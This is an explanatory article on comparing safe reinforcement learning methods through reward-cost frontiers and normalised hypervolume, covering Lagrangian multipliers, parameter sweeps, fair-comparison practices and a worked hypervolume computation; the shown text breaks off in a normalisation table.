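# Reward-risk frontiers and hypervolume for comparing safe reinforcement learning methods

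## What safe reinforcement learning methods trade off

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also counts unwanted events and tries to keep that count low while reward still grows. It is usually motivated by applications such as self-driving cars, factory robots and power grids. Most methods give up some reward to reduce the number of unwanted events, and they differ in how much reward they give up and how large a reduction they achieve.

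The running example is a simple robot that moves around a flat arena with a goal and circles on the floor that mark hazards. Each time the robot reaches the goal, a new one appears elsewhere. The example comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for measuring progress in safe reinforcement learning. The robot's policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns sensor readings into the next movement. An episode is one run of the task, 1,000 steps long in the original experiments, with the arena rearranged at random each time. The robot earns reward for moving closer to a goal and more for reaching it. The policy's return is the total reward in an episode, averaged over many episodes. Each step inside a hazard adds 1 to a separate tally, and the policy's cost is that tally's average total per episode.

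Reward and safety conflict because hazards tend to lie on the short route. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) plots single episodes of a very similar task for two policies. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost, drove the robot straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. CRPO, which switches to reducing cost whenever its estimate of cost exceeds the limit, avoided most of the hazards and reached 31 goals, only two fewer. One episode per policy can only illustrate the trade-off, however, and the loss of reward is much larger on other tasks.

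### A limit on cost

In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the field standardise on one formal statement of the problem, the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost and a cost limit $d$. The task is then to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

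$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ is expected return and $J_c$ is expected cost. Theoretical treatments usually discount later steps, while benchmarks mostly report plain totals. A problem can also carry several costs with a limit for each, but Ray and his co-authors fold everything unsafe into one. They set $d = 25$, which lets the robot spend 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazards on average. Single episodes may run well over that.

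Setting a limit on hazards spares the designer from having to choose, before training, a fixed penalty to subtract from the reward. Ray and colleagues object to fixed penalties because nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may stop the system from learning anything. OpenAI gives the example of a car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine before training and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. Under a constraint, the designer fixes the acceptable collision rate instead, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

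### The multiplier

The adjustable fine has a mathematical form. Lagrangian methods replace the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_{\pi} \; \big[\, J_r(\pi) - \lambda \,( J_c(\pi) - d ) \,\big],$$

in which $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Hold $\lambda$ still for a moment. The term $\lambda d$ is then a constant, so training maximises return minus $\lambda$ times cost, and every step in a hazard takes $\lambda$ off the robot's score. With a low multiplier the robot gains by cutting through hazards. With a very high one it does best by keeping clear of anything risky, and it collects few goals.

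The outer minimisation sets the fine, $\lambda$. While cost exceeds $d$, a larger $\lambda$ makes the bracket smaller, so $\lambda$ rises. Once cost drops below $d$, $\lambda$ falls, possibly to zero, where only reward counts. The simplest update adds a fixed fraction of the overshoot (cost minus $d$) to $\lambda$ after each round of training and never lets $\lambda$ go negative. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses a fraction of 0.035. With a limit of 25, $\lambda$ would rise by 0.525 for a robot with cost 40 and fall by 0.35 for a robot with cost 15. This rule tends to oscillate because it responds to accumulated violations. A common alternative uses a PID controller from engineering, which can also respond to the current overshoot and to how fast cost is rising.

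The right multiplier makes the two problems equivalent in theory, but in practice the limit holds only roughly. On the level-1 goal task with a cost limit of 10, Spoor and colleagues found that PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier ended at an average cost of 27.47, while the simpler update ended at 9.06. Two methods given the same limit seldom end at the same cost, so an evaluator has to compare policies that differ in both reward and cost.

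### Two methods and no winner

That same experiment has a third entry, a policy trained with a multiplier fixed in advance. It reached a return of 5.80 at a cost of 8.49. The policy with the simpler automatic update reached 6.62 at 9.06. Both are under the limit of 10, one earns about 14% more, and the other costs about 6% less. A reader who cares only about the limit will take the higher return. Judge the same two policies against a limit of 9, however, and the choice flips, because the higher earner no longer qualifies. (The spread between training runs is also large here, around 3 points of return for each method, so even the order on return is shaky.)

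Larger comparisons run into the same difficulty. Ray and colleagues averaged results over 18 tasks and scaled them so that unconstrained PPO scores 1 on every measure. With a Lagrange multiplier added, PPO scored 0.24 on return and TRPO, an older relative of PPO, scored 0.331. Both came close to satisfying the limit. But TRPO also had the higher cost rate (average cost per step over all of training), at 0.265 against 0.245. On the six tasks with the simplest robot, TRPO is ahead on both return and cost rate, but its cost rate is only 0.004 lower (0.274 against 0.278), which is too small a difference to mean much.

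*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common the deadlock is. It compares a new method with six others on five tasks under shared cost limits, which makes 30 pairings. In 13 of them, the new method was at least as good on both reward and risk, and better on at least one. In the other 17, it was better on one and worse on the other. The paper measures risk as an average over the worst episodes rather than all episodes, but the methods are compared in the same way.

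### Dominance and the frontier

In each of those 13 pairings, one policy dominates the other, meaning that it is no worse on either return or cost and better on at least one. Four results from Spoor and colleagues illustrate dominance on a companion task in which the robot circles a fixed point. All four use PPO with some form of Lagrange multiplier, so they can stand here as four settings of one method.

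| Point | Multiplier and cost limit | Return | Cost | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fixed, limit 10 | 43.42 | 3.91 | none |
| B | fixed, limit 25 | 45.16 | 4.75 | none |
| C | simple update, limit 25 | 41.80 | 19.94 | A and B |
| D | PID, limit 25 | 46.10 | 23.37 | none |

Plot cost along the bottom and return up the side, and better policies lie towards the upper left. C sits to the right of A and below it, so nobody who wants more return and less cost has a reason to choose C. Moving from A to B to D buys more return at more cost each time, and dominance has nothing to say about which of the three is best. Together they form the reward-cost frontier, the set of policies that no other policy of the method dominates. (The scatter between runs matters here too, since C's return varies by about 10 points from one run to the next.)

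Definitions of dominance differ slightly in the literature. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark built on operations research problems, keeps an algorithm unless another has both a higher reward and a lower violation. A policy that ties with another on cost but has a lower return passes that test and fails the one used here. This difference seldom matters, because exact ties between real-valued averages are rare. Ray and colleagues apply dominance only among policies that meet the limit, and they compare cost over training instead of the final policy's cost. Comparing cost over training can change the result, because a method may incur high costs before it learns a safe policy.

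On this plot, the multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of return that offsets one unit of cost. Going from B to D gains 0.94 of return for 18.62 of extra cost, or about 0.05 per unit. Going from A to B gains 1.74 for 0.84, or about 2.07 per unit. If the score is return minus $\lambda$ times cost, D is therefore best for $\lambda$ below 0.05, B between 0.05 and 2.07, and A above that. C is not best for any $\lambda$. The local slope of the frontier shows how much return a tighter cost limit sacrifices. On this task, Spoor and colleagues found that the frontier is steep up to a cost of roughly 20 and nearly flat beyond it, so tightening the limit from 150 to 100 would sacrifice little return, while tightening it from 20 to 5 could sacrifice a great deal.

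### A limit is different from a second objective

In the plot so far, lower cost is always better, but in the constrained problem, cost only has to stay within a limit. With a limit of 25, the solution among the four points is D, because it has the highest return of those that qualify. B has 2% less return than D and about a fifth of the cost, but its lower cost doesn't count in its favor under the constraint.

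Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, after which lowering the safety measure further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. The cost limit $d$ marks that point. They note that multi-objective reinforcement learning, which looks for good policies under different weightings of several goals, has no standard equivalent. An evaluator who fully accepted the argument would record every cost below $d$ as $d$. All policies that meet the limit would then have the same recorded cost, and would be ranked by return alone.

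How convincing this is depends on where $d$ comes from. If $d$ is the load a joint can tolerate under an engineering standard, a robot at half that load may well be no safer in any way that matters. Benchmark limits rarely have such a basis. For *HASARD*, a benchmark built on the video game Doom, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) chose the default limits by experiment, to make the tasks hard but leave some margin for error. Choosing a limit this way gives no reason to think that harm stops mattering just below it. They also observe that perfect safety is unattainable for road vehicles, so the aim becomes to reduce unsafe behaviour as far as possible, which is a second objective. Ray and his co-authors similarly prefer to count all costs during training, not only the excess over the limit, reasoning that equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. If that holds during training,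 it is hard to see why it would not hold for the finished policy, at least when each unit of cost represents a real collision.

For benchmark tasks, the case for looking at the whole frontier seems stronger. An evaluator with a firm risk limit $d$ can still draw the whole frontier first and cut it at $d$ afterwards. This leaves exactly the policies that would survive a comparison among safe policies only, because any policy that dominates one within the limit has equal or lower risk and is therefore also within the limit.

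Deleting the unsafe policies from the unconstrained frontier leaves the safe frontier because the quantity under the limit is also one of the axes. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with several performance objectives plus a separate safety constraint. In that setting, the deletion does not in general leave the safe frontier. Suppose a delivery robot is judged on speed and energy use, with a limit on collisions. An unsafe policy may beat a safe one on both speed and energy use, which removes the safe policy from the frontier. Deleting the unsafe policy later does not restore the safe one. Plotting return against one measure of risk and then applying the limit to another can cause the same error.

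### From a frontier to a number

The frontiers of two methods often cross, with one method achieving higher return at low cost and the other at high cost. Hypervolume ranks such methods by the area each frontier dominates, measured from a reference point with poor return and high cost. The ranking depends on choices that the evaluator has to make and defend.

The evaluator must choose which settings to run so that each method yields a curve rather than a single point, and decide how to compute and scale the area. They must also choose a reference point and check whether the ranking changes when it moves. They need to handle random seeds and averages over tasks in a way that doesn't mistake noise for a difference between methods. Finally, they must choose which measure of risk to plot, check whether other rankings, such as the highest return at a fixed risk limit, agree with the result, and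 judge how much the comparison shows about the safety of a policy in use.

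## Producing a reward-cost frontier for each method

To draw a method's frontier, an evaluator trains the method at several values of one setting, called the control, measures the return and cost of each trained policy, and removes the dominated policies. A good control varies cost across the whole range of interest, so that the policies trace a curve instead of being nearly identical.

### Choosing the control

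The most direct control is a fixed multiplier. The evaluator picks a value of $\lambda$, trains a policy with it, and repeats with other values. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm works, and the result doesn't depend on how well a rule adjusts $\lambda$ during training. But the evaluator doesn't know in advance what cost each multiplier will give, and a fixed multiplier can skip parts of a frontier. For example, if three policies lie on a straight line in the plot, one value of $\lambda$ makes them equally good, and any other value favours one of the two ends.

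Sweeping the cost limit avoids that gap and suits more methods, including CRPO, which takes a limit but has no multiplier. The evaluator can give every method the same limits and see how well each one keeps to them. But the sweep works only if the method responds to the limit, and each limit needs its own training runs, just as each multiplier does.

A Lagrangian method also has a starting value for its multiplier. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) varied this value in *SHAPO* for a version of TRPO with a PID-controlled multiplier. SHAPO makes learning more cautious by computing each update at a slightly worsened copy of the policy, and it improved the trade-off at every starting value they tried. On navigation tasks they measure cost over all of training, so a high starting multiplier helps from the first episode. The starting value should have little effect on the finished policy, because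 its influence gradually fades if the multiplier adjusts well. The exception is a cost limit of zero. Cost can never fall below that limit, so the multiplier can only rise, even if it started too high.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, design their method for that zero limit and sweep a parameter they call the safety bias. Like TRPO, the method restricts how far the policy may change in one update. If $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost within reach of the current policy $\pi_k$, the next policy must satisfy

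$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the safety bias. Suppose the current cost is 40 and one update could bring it down to 36. With $\beta = 0.75$ the update must lower cost by at least 3, and it can use the remaining freedom to raise reward. Wagner and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.6 to 0.9 and got a nearly straight frontier of reward against the share of episodes with no cost at all.

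Wagner and colleagues also prove that, in a problem with finitely many states and actions, the idealised update ends at a policy with the lowest achievable cost and the best return among lowest-cost policies, for every $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1. With exact updates and unlimited training, all the settings would therefore end at the same point. The measured frontier must come from approximations and from stopping after 20 million steps, so it may well move with longer training. Users also cannot directly request a positive cost limit through the safety bias.

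Training one policy that accepts a cost limit at run time takes the least computation. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with RCDT, which learns from a fixed collection of recorded episodes. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, learns to predict the next action from the recent history and two extra inputs, the return and the cost still to come in that episode. At run time the user sets these inputs to a desired return and a cost limit, and the program subtracts the observed reward and cost from them after every step. For ten limits and five random seeds, an evaluator would need five training runs instead of fifty. Bai and colleagues tested each policy at three limits without retraining it, and retrained the competing methods that depend on a fixed limit.

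The policy may not meet a limit set at run time. In the analysis by Bai and colleagues, the bound on the gap between requested and obtained totals is proportional to $(1/\alpha + 2)H^2$, where $H$ is the episode length and $\alpha$ is a lower bound on the probability that an episode collected like the recorded ones has the requested combination of return and cost. If $\alpha$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound becomes 8.5 times as large. The actual gap may be much smaller than the bound, but a user who requests high return at very low cost may be requesting a combination that is rare in the data.

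Methods in one comparison can use different controls, since the frontier shows only the resulting return and cost, but they need to cover the same range of costs.

### The range and the price of a sweep

The March 2026 version of Spoor and colleagues' paper shows what a thorough sweep takes. It covers eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the maintained successor of Safety Gym. In four navigation tasks, a simple robot circles a point, drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box, and incurs cost for touching hazards or leaving the permitted area. In the other four, which are velocity tasks, simulated animals and walking machines (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant) earn reward for moving forward and incur cost for exceeding a speed limit.

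For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, each about 21% larger than the last, and repeated every setting with 10 random seeds. Each run lasted 35 million steps and took about 23 core-hours. The sweep took 2,000 runs, and they used another 480 to compare a fixed multiplier, the simple update and the PID update at two cost limits per task. All 2,480 runs took about 57,000 core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core machine. At the same rate, a smaller sweep of 10 settings and 5 seeds would take about 1,150 core-hours for each method on each task.

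The range of settings should run from nearly unconstrained behaviour to a policy that collects very little reward. A multiplier of 0 gives ordinary PPO, the least constrained setting. If cost is still rising steeply as the multiplier reaches its smallest value, the range doesn't extend low enough. Spoor and colleagues had a similar problem on Hopper, where the multiplier they selected for a cost limit of 400 was 0.07, below the smallest value in their sweep. When the cost limit is varied instead, the highest useful limit is the cost of a policy trained without any constraint, because raising the limit further changes nothing.

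Spoor and colleagues could use one range of multipliers for eight tasks only because they rescale cost's influence on the policy so that reward and cost have equal influence at $\lambda = 1$. Without this rescaling, a multiplier that suits returns in the single digits would have almost no effect on tasks with returns in the thousands. With it, however, $\lambda$ no longer equals the amount of return that offsets one unit of cost. Evenly spaced multipliers also don't produce evenly spaced costs, so it seems sensible to start with a coarse sweep and then add settings where the plot has gaps.

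### Evaluating the policies and deleting dominated points

Once training ends, the evaluator freezes each policy, runs it on new episodes, and averages return and cost. Policies usually output a probability distribution over actions, so the evaluator must choose between sampling from it and always taking its central action. This choice can change the measured cost, so it should be the same for all methods.

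An evaluator can then find the frontier by sorting the policies from lowest cost to highest, with the higher return first where costs tie. Going down the list, the evaluator keeps a policy only if its return exceeds that of every policy kept so far. Averaging over seeds before sorting makes sense, since a frontier of single runs would favour lucky ones. The discarded policies should stay in the published data because they show at which settings the method broke down.

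Spoor and colleagues instead draw a smoothed curve through the averages for all their multipliers. On most tasks the difference is probably small, since return and cost both fall as the multiplier grows. On Push and Hopper, return rises slightly over short stretches as the multiplier grows and cost falls, so some settings there dominate others. Spoor and colleagues suspect that smoothing and the large spread between seeds cause this.

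### Three shapes and what the slope means

Spoor and colleagues highlight three frontier shapes. The frontier for the circling task, described in the previous section, is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat afterwards. On Button, the slope is roughly constant. On Hopper, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter until about 300, and then steep again.

Spoor and colleagues use the slope to measure how restrictive a cost limit is, and they warn that a restrictive limit does not necessarily make learning hard. They find steeper frontiers on the velocity tasks than on the navigation tasks and conclude that the velocity constraints are more restrictive, but they also trace the difference to the scale of return and cost. The slope depends on the units of both axes, so a return in the thousands makes any curve look steep. Slopes are therefore informative within one task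 but of little use for comparing tasks unless the evaluator rescales the axes first.

A method can do well on a steep stretch and poorly on a flat one, so Spoor and colleagues recommend at least two cost limits per task, one from each kind of stretch. The table lists these limits, along with the multiplier they selected for a limit of 25 and the average cost it produced.

| Task | Recommended cost limits | Multiplier selected for a limit of 25 | Cost obtained |
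|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 20, 150 | 0.80 | 4.75 |
| Goal | 15, 40 | 2.31 | 25.48 |
| Button | 50, 150 | 4.33 | 14.11 |
| Push | 10, 50 | 0.73 | 28.05 |
| Hopper | 5, 200, 400 | 1.11 | 6.31 |
| Walker2d | 5, 400 | 1.19 | 2.96 |
| HalfCheetah | 5, 400 | 1.70 | 4.82 |
| Ant | 5, 400 | 1.28 | 0.52 |

No task's recommendations include the customary limit of 25. The last column also shows that it is hard to hit a chosen cost with a fixed multiplier. All eight multipliers were meant to give a cost near 25, but five of the eight policies ended below 7. Spoor and colleagues attribute the miss on Button to the smoothing of the curve. This doesn't harm the frontier, which only needs a good spread of costs, but a user who wants a policy at a cost of 25 would have to search for it.

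### A frontier belongs to the algorithm that produced it

Such a curve appears to depend on the algorithm as well as the task, although Spoor and colleagues describe their frontiers as the geometry of the underlying problem. In a supplementary experiment, they repeated the sweep on the circling task with SAC. SAC is off-policy, meaning that it keeps learning from stored experience of earlier policies, whereas PPO learns only from fresh experience. The SAC frontier had a different shape, and PPO achieved the better trade-off. The SAC sweep had only 15 multipliers and 5 seeds on one task, so it is weak evidence about off-policy algorithms in general.

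Policies B and D from the previous section have returns of 45.16 and 46.10 and costs of 4.75 and 23.37. If a coin toss before each episode decides which one controls the robot, the average return is 45.63 and the average cost is 14.06, halfway between the two. Changing the odds can produce any point on the straight line from B to D. The best achievable frontier of average return against average cost therefore never falls below a line between two of its points, which means it can't become steeper as cost rises. The PPO curve for Hopper does become steeper above a cost of 300, so it can't be the best achievable frontier there. Either noise and smoothing distort the curve, or PPO missed better policies.

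Few engineers would want a robot's safety to depend on a random choice, but the argument only needs the averages. An empirical frontier shows what one algorithm reached with one network, one set of hyperparameters (the settings that govern training) and one length of training. Apart from noise, it is a lower bound on what is achievable. A flat stretch means that this algorithm gained little reward from extra cost, but a better algorithm might still gain a lot.

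### A sweep that produced no curve

In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran a small sweep on a simulated racing circuit with barricades on the track, where each step in contact with a barrier incurs a cost of 1. Their method raises the multiplier when a crash looks imminent, based on a vision-language model's score of how well a camera image matches a written phrase. The baseline lacks this early warning but keeps a reward bonus from the same model, so it is not ordinary PPO with a multiplier.

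| Cost limit | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| 25 | 63.8 | 40.7 |
| 35 | 63.9 | 46.5 |

The baseline's cost exceeded the limit in all three settings, and the tightest limit didn't give the lowest cost. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the baseline has no usable frontier over this range. They place their own method, with a return of 31.8 and a cost of 22.5, off the baseline's frontier. They take this as evidence that early warning does more than tighten the limit.

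I think the sweep is too weak to support the second conclusion. The limits of 15 and 35 had one training run each. At a limit of 25, the standard deviation of cost across three runs was 6.1, slightly more than the difference between the best and worst cost in the table. Training lasted 1 million steps, so the multiplier may not have had time to grow. Most importantly, neither method's points dominate the other's, and no baseline policy had a cost near 22.5, so we don't know what return the baseline would earn there.

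The bonus may explain why return hardly moved. At every step, the baseline receives 0.1 times a score between 0 and 1 for how well the image matches descriptions of good driving. If the reported return includes this bonus, an average score of 0.62 would add 62 points over 1,000 steps, regardless of how the car drove. PPO without the bonus had a return of 1.3 on the same track. The full method shrinks the bonus when the model's uncertainty is high, which would also explain its much lower return. If so, no control could have traced a meaningful frontier, because return would barely reflect driving performance.

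An evaluator who gets a cluster like this can first train for longer, try a wider range of limits, and check what the return contains. The evaluator can then train with a very large fixed multiplier. If cost still stays near 40, the rule that adjusts the multiplier is not the main problem.

### The limit requested and the cost obtained

Limit tracking is how closely a policy's cost matches the limit the evaluator requested. Spoor and colleagues compared the simple multiplier update with the PID update on eight tasks, with two limits per task. The simple update exceeded the limit in 4 of 16 cases, never by more than 2.75. The PID update exceeded it in 7 of 16, and in one case the cost was nearly three times the limit. These costs are averages over 10 seeds, and individual runs can miss by more. They tried only one configuration of the PID controller, so another might track better.

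A reward-cost plot doesn't show how closely a method meets its cost limits, because its horizontal axis shows the cost obtained rather than the limit requested. Suppose two methods are given limits of 10, 25 and 50. The first obtains costs of 10, 25 and 50, the second obtains 25, 50 and 80, and their returns are equal wherever their costs agree. Their points lie on the same curve, but a user who requests a limit of 10 from the second method gets a policy with two and a half times the permitted cost. Spoor and colleagues observed this in their data, where policies that missed their limits still lay close to the frontier. These policies offered a reasonable trade-off, but not at the cost requested.

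Undershooting the cost limit also matters, though less than exceeding it. A policy that obtains a cost of 5 under a limit of 25 is safe by the user's standard but may have given up return unnecessarily. The lost return is small where the frontier is flat and can be large where it is steep.

Bai and colleagues report the ratio of cost to the cost limit, which directly shows how closely a policy tracks the limit. A ratio above 1 means the policy broke it. RCDT's ratio averaged 0.95 over 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but it was above 1.6 on 4 of them, reaching 2.46, and only 0.01 on Walker2d. Each task's ratio is itself an average over three limits, which can hide a miss at the tightest one. The Constrained Decision Transformer, RCDT's predecessor without the added cost penalty, exceeded a ratio of 1 on 8 of the 17 tasks.

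A second plot solves this problem. It shows the requested limit on the x-axis and the obtained cost on the y-axis, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The racing baseline would appear as a nearly horizontal row of points far above the diagonal. The plot doesn't apply to fixed multipliers and safety biases because they have no requested cost. Users of those methods have to train several policies and measure the cost of each.

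### Keeping the comparison fair

Every method should get the same number of tuning runs, and those runs should be kept out of the final comparison. When Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to existing methods, they froze those methods' settings and tuned only the two that SHAPO introduces. This isolates what SHAPO adds, but it also gives the new version extra attempts at a good result. Wagner and colleagues also gave their own method more tuning, searching over its safety bias while running its competitors on a software library's default settings.

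Every method should train for the same number of steps. On tasks from the same family of benchmarks, Spoor and colleagues trained for 35 million steps, Wagner and colleagues for 20 million, Mani and colleagues for 10 million, and Tetteh and Fleming for 1 million. It is therefore risky to overlay frontiers from different papers, even when the task has the same name. Methods trained for the same number of steps can still differ in computing time. In a timing test by Wagner and colleagues, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier took roughly 270 times as long as SB-TRPO on each round of updates. An evaluator can fix the number of steps and also report the computing time.

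Each method should also be run at the same number of settings, since a method with more points has more chances of a good one. Wagner and colleagues plot SB-TRPO at several safety biases, but they ran its competitors at a cost limit of 0 and only a few of them also at 15. On a goal task with a limit of 0, RCPO, a Lagrangian method, incurred no cost in 85% of episodes, but its return was about zero (counting any episode with a violation as 0). At a limit of 15, the share of cost-free episodes fell to 71% and the return rose to 1.0. SB-TRPO had a cost-free share of 68% and a return of 1.6, so neither method dominates the other on this task. Limits of 5 or 10 might have filled in more of RCPO's frontier.

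Evaluation should use fresh episodes and a frozen policy. Spoor and colleagues average over the last 5% of training, and Wagner and colleagues over the last 50 training episodes, while the policy is still changing. If a multiplier oscillates so that cost alternates between 10 and 40, the evaluator records an average cost of 25, which none of the policies had.

Fresh episodes must also use scenarios the policy has not trained on. Tetteh and Fleming tested driving policies in MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, with seeds 10,000 to 10,019. The simulator selects a scenario by taking the remainder when the seed is divided by the number of scenarios. With the default of 100 scenarios, the test seeds selected scenarios 0 to 19, which were in the training set. Both methods had costs above four times the limit in about 40% of episodes. After Tetteh and Fleming raised the number of scenarios to 10,000,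 the rate was 41% for the baseline and 26% for their method. By the formula they give, however, the test seeds still select scenarios 0 to 19, so it is unclear how the change made the test scenarios new. It would be safer to record which scenarios the simulator loads in training and testing, and compare the two lists.

Finally, the evaluator must not use test results to choose which checkpoint (saved version of a policy) to report. If 20 checkpoints have the same true cost, and their measured costs have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 2, the lowest measured cost will on average be about 3.7 below the true cost. The evaluator can avoid this bias by reporting the final checkpoint of every run, or by choosing a checkpoint on one set of episodes and measuring its return and cost on another.

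## Computing the normalised hypervolume

A sweep produces several points for each method, and hypervolume reduces them to one number. Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele introduced it in 1998 to compare evolutionary algorithms, which search by repeatedly varying a population of candidate solutions and keeping the better ones. On a problem with several objectives, such an algorithm produces a set of trade-offs, as a sweep does. Later researchers also used hypervolume to guide the search itself, as *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen, 2018) describes. In *Hypervolume-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé built a reinforcement learning agent that picks the action that adds the most hypervolume.

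### The area under a staircase

Each policy covers a rectangle on the plot of return against cost, with the policy's own point at one corner and a reference point at the opposite corner. The evaluator fixes the same reference point for all methods, with a poor return $R_{\text{ref}}$ and a high cost $c_{\text{ref}}$. The rectangle contains every pair of return and cost that is worse than the policy's but better than the reference. A method's hypervolume is the total area its rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

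Friedrich and colleagues define hypervolume for any number of objectives, so their rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume. With one return and one cost, the definition reduces to an integral. Let $R^*(c)$ be the best return among the method's policies with cost $c$ or less, and let $c_{\min}$ be the lowest cost that any of them reaches. Then

$$\mathrm{HV} = \int_{c_{\min}}^{c_{\text{ref}}} \max\big(R^*(c) - R_{\text{ref}},\, 0\big)\, dc .$$

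The curve $R^*(c)$ is a staircase. It stays flat until the cost reaches that of the next better policy, and then it jumps. To compute the area, sort the policies by cost, keep a running record of the best return so far, and add one rectangle per step:

```python
def hypervolume(policies, ref_cost, ref_return):
    area, best, last_cost = 0.0, ref_return, 0.0
    for cost, ret in sorted(policies):
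        if cost >= ref_cost:
            break
        area += (cost - last_cost) * (best - ref_return)
        best, last_cost = max(best, ret), cost
    return area + (ref_cost - last_cost) * (best - ref_return)
```

The record starts at the reference return, so a policy that earns less than that adds nothing. Dominated policies don't change the record, so there is no need to delete them first.

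Take two methods with two policies each. Method A has (cost, return) points (5, 10) and (15, 14), and method B has (10, 8) and (20, 22). The reference point has cost 25 and return 0.

| Method | Cost range | Best return so far | Area added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 to 15 | 10 | 100 |
| A | 15 to 25 | 14 | 140 |
| B | 10 to 20 | 8 | 80 |
| B | 20 to 25 | 22 | 110 |

A scores 240 and B scores 190. B has the highest return of the four policies, but its cost of 20 leaves a rectangle only 5 units wide.

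A published score lets us check the arithmetic. Van Moffaert and colleagues tested agents on Deep Sea Treasure, a small game in which more valuable treasures take longer to reach. Their reference point was 25 time steps and a treasure value of 0. One agent that maximised a weighted sum of the two objectives found only the treasures worth 1 and 124. In the game's usual layout, these lie 1 and 19 steps from the start, so the area is 18 × 1 + 6 × 124 = 762, the score they report.

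With two objectives, one return and one cost, sorting takes most of the computing time, which grows as $n \log n$ for $n$ policies. Friedrich and colleagues note that the same rate holds for three objectives, but that no exact algorithm can stay fast as the number of objectives grows, unless P = NP.

Software for multi-objective reinforcement learning usually treats higher values as better on every axis. *Performance indicators*, a documentation page for the MORL-Baselines library, lists a hypervolume function that takes a reference point and a list of value vectors. To use it here, an evaluator would enter cost as a negative number, so method A's points become (−5, 10) and (−15, 14) and the reference point becomes (−25, 0). The page lists no normalisation option, so the evaluator has to do the division separately.

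### Reading the normalised score

An area of 240 is in units of return times cost, which is hard to interpret. The usual remedy is to choose an ideal point as well, with a low cost $c_{\text{id}}$ and a high return $R_{\text{id}}$. Together with the reference point it closes a box, and the normalised hypervolume is the share of the box that the method covers:

$$\mathrm{NHV} = \frac{\mathrm{HV}}{(c_{\text{ref}} - c_{\text{id}})\,(R_{\text{id}} - R_{\text{ref}})} .$$

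With an ideal cost of 0 and an ideal return of 25, the box has an area of 625. Method A then scores 0.384 and method B scores 0.304.

This number has a direct meaning for someone who doesn't yet know the cost limit. Dividing by the height of the box turns each return into a scaled return, which is 0 at the reference and 1 at the ideal. Dividing by the width turns the integral over cost into an average over cost limits. As long as all the points lie inside the box,

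$$\mathrm{NHV} = \mathbb{E}_{d}\left[\frac{\max\big(R^*(d) - R_{\text{ref}},\,0\big)}{R_{\text{id}} - R_{\text{ref}}}\right], \qquad d \text{ uniform between } c_{\text{id}} \text{ and } c_{\text{ref}},$$

where a limit $d$ below the method's lowest cost counts as zero. In words, somebody draws a cost limit at random from the box and picks the best measured policy within it, and the score is the scaled return they get on average.

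For method A, a fifth of the limits fall below 5 and give a scaled return of 0. Two fifths fall between 5 and 15 and give 10/25, or 0.4, and the remaining two fifths give 14/25, or 0.56. The average is 0.16 + 0.224 = 0.384. For B, two fifths of the limits give 0, and most of the score comes from the top fifth, where the scaled return is 0.88. Multiplying the scores by 25 gives average returns of 9.6 for A and 7.6 for B.

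A's score of 0.384 is also the probability that at least one of its policies meets both a required return and a cost limit drawn at random from the box.

This reading assumes that limits are uniformly distributed, so a limit between 0 and 5 matters as much as one between 20 and 25. A user whose limits always fall between 20 and 25 would get a return of 22 from B and 14 from A, so the average would not help them choose. If some limits are more likely than others, the evaluator can weight the integral by their probability.

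The user also picks policies by the cost they obtained, so hypervolume, like the reward-cost plot, does not penalise poor limit tracking. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem in *GraphAllocBench* with policies that take the user's preferences as an input. Such a policy can score well because some of its solutions are excellent, but may still give a poor solution to a user who asks for a particular trade-off. In safe reinforcement learning, a plot of requested against obtained cost would reveal this.

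Counting an unreachable risk limit as zero amounts to giving a user with that limit the reference return. This makes sense if the reference return is what a robot earns when switched off, but less sense if it is far below that.

### Three ways to normalise

Researchers divide the hypervolume by different quantities, so the resulting scores aren't interchangeable. Two of the three common formulas need a best known frontier $F^*$, which the evaluator gets by pooling the policies of all methods and removing the dominated ones. In the example, $F^*$ consists of (5, 10), (15, 14) and (20, 22). It excludes B's lower-cost policy because A's policy at cost 5 earns more reward.

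| Normalisation | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | HV divided by the area of the box | 0.384 | 0.304 |
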